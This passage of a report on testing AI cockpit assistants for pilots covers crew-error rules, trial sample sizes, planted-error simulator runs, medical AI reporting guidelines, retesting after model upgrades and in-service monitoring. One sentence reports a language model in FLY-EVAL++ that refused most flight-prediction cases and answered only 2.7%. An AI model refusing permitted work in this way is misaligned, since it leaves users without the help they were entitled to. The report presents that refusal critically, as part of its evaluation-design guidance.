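Eye tracking can show where pilots look while the assistant is working. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a test of an assistant called AIR-DA that used eye tracking in three phases of simulated flight and also recorded the pilots' strategic decisions, workload and awareness of the situation. In the trial proposed here, eye tracking could show whether crews check the engine instruments less often when the assistant names the failed engine.

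### Crew errors and rule 25.1302

Certification practice suggests what else observers should record. Rule 25.1302 in both the US and European requirements for large aircraft covers equipment the crew uses in flight. Controls and information must be clear and suited to the task, and pilots must be able to predict what the equipment will do and intervene where appropriate. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help trained crews manage the errors they are reasonably likely to make with it. The rule does not cover deliberate misuse or errors of manual flying skill.

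Before the trial, the developer should list the errors a crew is likely to make when using the assistant, such as asking about the wrong engine, following outdated advice, mistaking a generated comment for the manufacturer's text or taking the assistant's silence to mean that all is well. Observers can then record whether each error occurred, what alerted the crew to it and how long recovery took.

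The rule does not set a permitted error rate or a number of crews to test. A developer could use the trial as part of the evidence for compliance, but would have to agree with the regulator on what is enough. A tablet that is not part of the aircraft's installed equipment falls outside the rule, although its users can make the same errors.

### How many crews the trial needs

The number of crews depends mainly on how small an improvement the researchers want to detect. Suppose crews with the electronic checklist succeed in 80% of runs and the assistant raises this to 90%. The researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the improvement if it is real. If each crew flies once, the number needed in each group is

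n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.10)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 199.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.85 is the average of the two success rates. Four groups would require 796 crews, or 1,592 pilots if every crew has two. The same formula gives very different numbers for improvements of other sizes.

| Success without the assistant | Success with it | Crews per group |
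|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 82 |
| 80% | 90% | 199 |
| 90% | 95% | 435 |
| 80% | 85% | 906 |

These figures assume one main comparison, which the researchers must choose in advance. The best choice is to compare the assistant with the electronic checklist, because an operator could buy the checklist instead. If the researchers added a second main comparison, with present tools, a common correction for two comparisons would raise the requirement from 199 to 242 crews per group.

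Even a test with 199 crews could easily miss a rare, dangerous error by the assistant. Finding such errors requires the much larger tests on recorded or simulated cases described earlier.

### Flying several scenarios with each crew

Few researchers could recruit 1,592 pilots, so each crew would probably have to fly several scenarios. Four runs by one crew tell less than one run by each of four crews, because a strong crew tends to do well every time. The earlier formula for related test cases applies here too. If the correlation between a crew's results is 0.2, an assumed value, each group needs

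199 × [1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2] ≈ 318 runs, or 80 crews flying four runs each.

The whole trial would then need 320 crews instead of 796, but it would take 1,280 simulator runs instead of 796. If each run lasts half an hour, that is 640 hours instead of 398. If the correlation were 0.5, each group would need 125 crews. A small preliminary study can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

Crews also behave differently with repetition because they get tired, learn the simulator and begin to expect trouble. Varying the order of conditions helps. Wen and colleagues used a Latin square, which puts each condition first, second and third equally often. But this does not restore surprise or lost trust. Most of Arnold and colleagues' control group stopped using the language model after a bad first scenario.

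Crews in the planted-error group should receive only one planted error, in a run chosen at random from their last three. If 48 of the 80 crews recovered from the error, the recovery rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 70%. The researchers would compare this rate with how crews using only the electronic checklist handled the same scenarios. They would analyze any runs after the error separately, since a crew that has just caught one mistake may be looking for another.

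The trial also needs a variety of scenarios, for the same reason the tests on recorded cases do. With 20 scenarios and 320 runs per group, each group would fly every scenario 16 times. The analysis must account for differences between scenarios as well as between crews, which may further increase the number of runs needed.

The results can then feed into the formula for team accuracy. Suppose tests on recorded cases show that the assistant is right 97% of the time, and the simulator trial shows that crews succeed 92% of the time with good advice and 60% with bad advice. Crews using the assistant should then succeed in about

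0.97 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.60 ≈ 91% of emergencies.

A large gap between this figure and the ordinary assistant group's result would need explaining. For instance, the planted errors might have been easier to catch than the assistant's own.

### Lessons from medicine

Medical researchers also have to test advice that an expert may accept or reject, and two of their reporting guidelines would transfer well to aviation. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early, small-scale trials of an AI system in live care. CONSORT-AI covers randomized trials, and its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plans for those trials.

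The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. It covers how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice, how their performance changed as they learned to use it and whether anyone modified the system during the study. It omits user trust because there is no accepted way to measure it, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*. The guideline's developers had mixed opinions on modifying a system partway through a study, which can improve the system but makes the results harder to interpret. A developer might reasonably fix the assistant between sessions of a small early study, but nobody should modify it during the four-group trial.

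*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) lists the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the general rules for trials. Researchers must state the system's version, explain how they handled poor or missing input data, and describe the system's errors or justify not analyzing them. In aviation, the item on input data would cover a blocked airspeed probe or a lost data link.

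Publishing a checklist does not ensure that researchers follow it. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) found that 19 studies of AI for glaucoma met 84.7% of the general items in the DECIDE-AI guideline but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. About half of those studies came out before the guideline, so the results partly reflect how researchers report without it. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found better reporting in 65 randomized trials, all published after the CONSORT-AI guideline. The median trial met 90% of the items, although researchers reported using the guideline in only ten trials. They often omitted details such as the version of the algorithm.

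### A reporting table for cockpit assistants

The table adapts these lessons to cockpit assistants and compares four published evaluations against them. The V-CoP entry uses only the abstract by Li and colleagues, so the full paper may report more.

| Item to report | V-CoP (abstract) | LeRAAT | LISA study | AeroCopilotBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | No | Model name only | Name of the comparison model only | Yes |
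| Manuals and their revisions | No | Types of manual only | Handbook, no revision | Yes |
| Scenarios | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusions, with reasons | No | No | Reason, but no number | All planned runs counted |
| Counts with confidence intervals | Percentages only | No success rates | Mostly percentages, no intervals | Counts, no intervals |
| Results by severity of error | No | No | Crashes only | Partly |
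| Response-time percentiles | No | No | No | No |
| Abstentions | No | No | No | No |
| Every harmful case | No | No | Two crashes after wrong advice | Totals and examples |

AeroCopilotBench does best on the technical items. Yuan and colleagues give the models' settings and the Piper handbook's revision (the fifteenth, dated August 2002). They also plan to release the record of every run, which would let others examine each harmful case.

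Excluding participants can change a result considerably. The LISA study's results leave out pilots who declined to fly, although declining was a safe choice. If one assistant persuaded more pilots to decline, leaving them out would hide its benefit. Researchers should report how many crews were assigned to each group, how many flew and why the others did not.

A cockpit evaluation should report how many emergencies it presented and how many the assistant answered correctly, answered wrongly, answered too late and did not answer at all. In *FLY-EVAL++* (2026), a test of flight prediction, one language model answered only 2.7% of the cases and refused most of the others, so its average error on the cases it answered was not enough to judge whether it was fit to use.

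The report should include every harmful case, even those where the crew corrected the assistant's wrong advice. For each case, it should give the data the assistant received, its exact words, the crew's response and the outcome. Readers can then judge whether the crew recovered because of training or luck.

### When a change requires new tests

An upgrade can make an assistant worse at particular emergencies, and average success rates can hide most of the change. Yuan and colleagues tested both GLM-5.1 and its successor, GLM-5.2. The newer model's overall success rate was lower, at 45.7% compared with 53.0%, but the gap between the models was far larger in some scenarios. When a Piper engine failed in flight, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 33 of 36 runs and GLM-5.2 in 13. In Cessna landings without engine power, GLM-5.1 succeeded in two of 24 runs and GLM-5.2 in 12.

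The table proposes the least testing that each kind of change should trigger.

| Change | Minimum new testing |
|---|---|
| Revised manual | Check every stored procedure against the new text and repeat all retrieval tests |
| New prompt or search settings | Repeat all recorded and simulated cases and add unseen ones |
| New model version | The same, then repeat the planted-error runs with crews if the kinds of error have changed |
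| New display, voice or timing of advice | Repeat the simulator trial |
| New aircraft type or new job | Start again from the first stage |

A revision to the manual can change an assistant's answers about procedures whose text has not changed, because a new passage may displace an old one in the search results. A small edit to the prompt can also affect many answers; for example, an instruction to be brief could cause a model to leave out conditions. After either change, developers should examine every case in which a right answer has become wrong, even if the overall score has risen.

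An assistant needs testing with new crews when the way it presents advice changes, because people may then use the same advice differently. After the Learjet flights, the Stanford team built a version that talks to pilots and has vision capabilities. Results from those flights would be useful background, but they could not show whether pilots catch spoken mistakes as often as written ones.

Developers also have to detect changes to the model that they did not make. If another company hosts the model, developers should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and regularly test it on a standard set of cases. An unexpected shift in the answers would be a reason to withdraw the assistant until someone finds the cause.

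### What to monitor in service

Liu and colleagues call for documentation of every software change and a robust plan for surveillance after deployment. For a cockpit assistant, that means recording the software and manual versions, the input data, the advice, the response time and what the crew did each time the crew uses the assistant. From these records, the operator can calculate false alarms per flight hour and the shares of late answers, abstentions and rejected advice.

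The operator should decide in advance which results would trigger an investigation. Suppose the assistant is allowed one false alarm per 10,000 hours and the fleet flies 50,000 hours a month, so that an assistant just meeting the limit would average five false alarms a month. Eleven or more would occur by chance in only about 1.4% of months, so 11 would be a reasonable threshold. A single case of dangerous advice should be enough to suspend the function that gave it while investigators look into it, even if the crew caught the mistake.

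Service records accumulate evidence about emergencies slowly. At one emergency per 10,000 hours, half a million flight hours would yield about 50. If the assistant gave no dangerous advice in any of them, its true rate of dangerous advice could still be almost 6%. Pilot reports will help find problems, but pilots may not notice an error, or may not report one that did no harm. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of ordinary uses.

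If crews reject less of an assistant's advice over time, the assistant may be getting better or crews may have stopped checking its advice. Operators can tell which by tracking how often crews catch wrong advice that instructors plant in simulator training, and comparing the rate from year to year.
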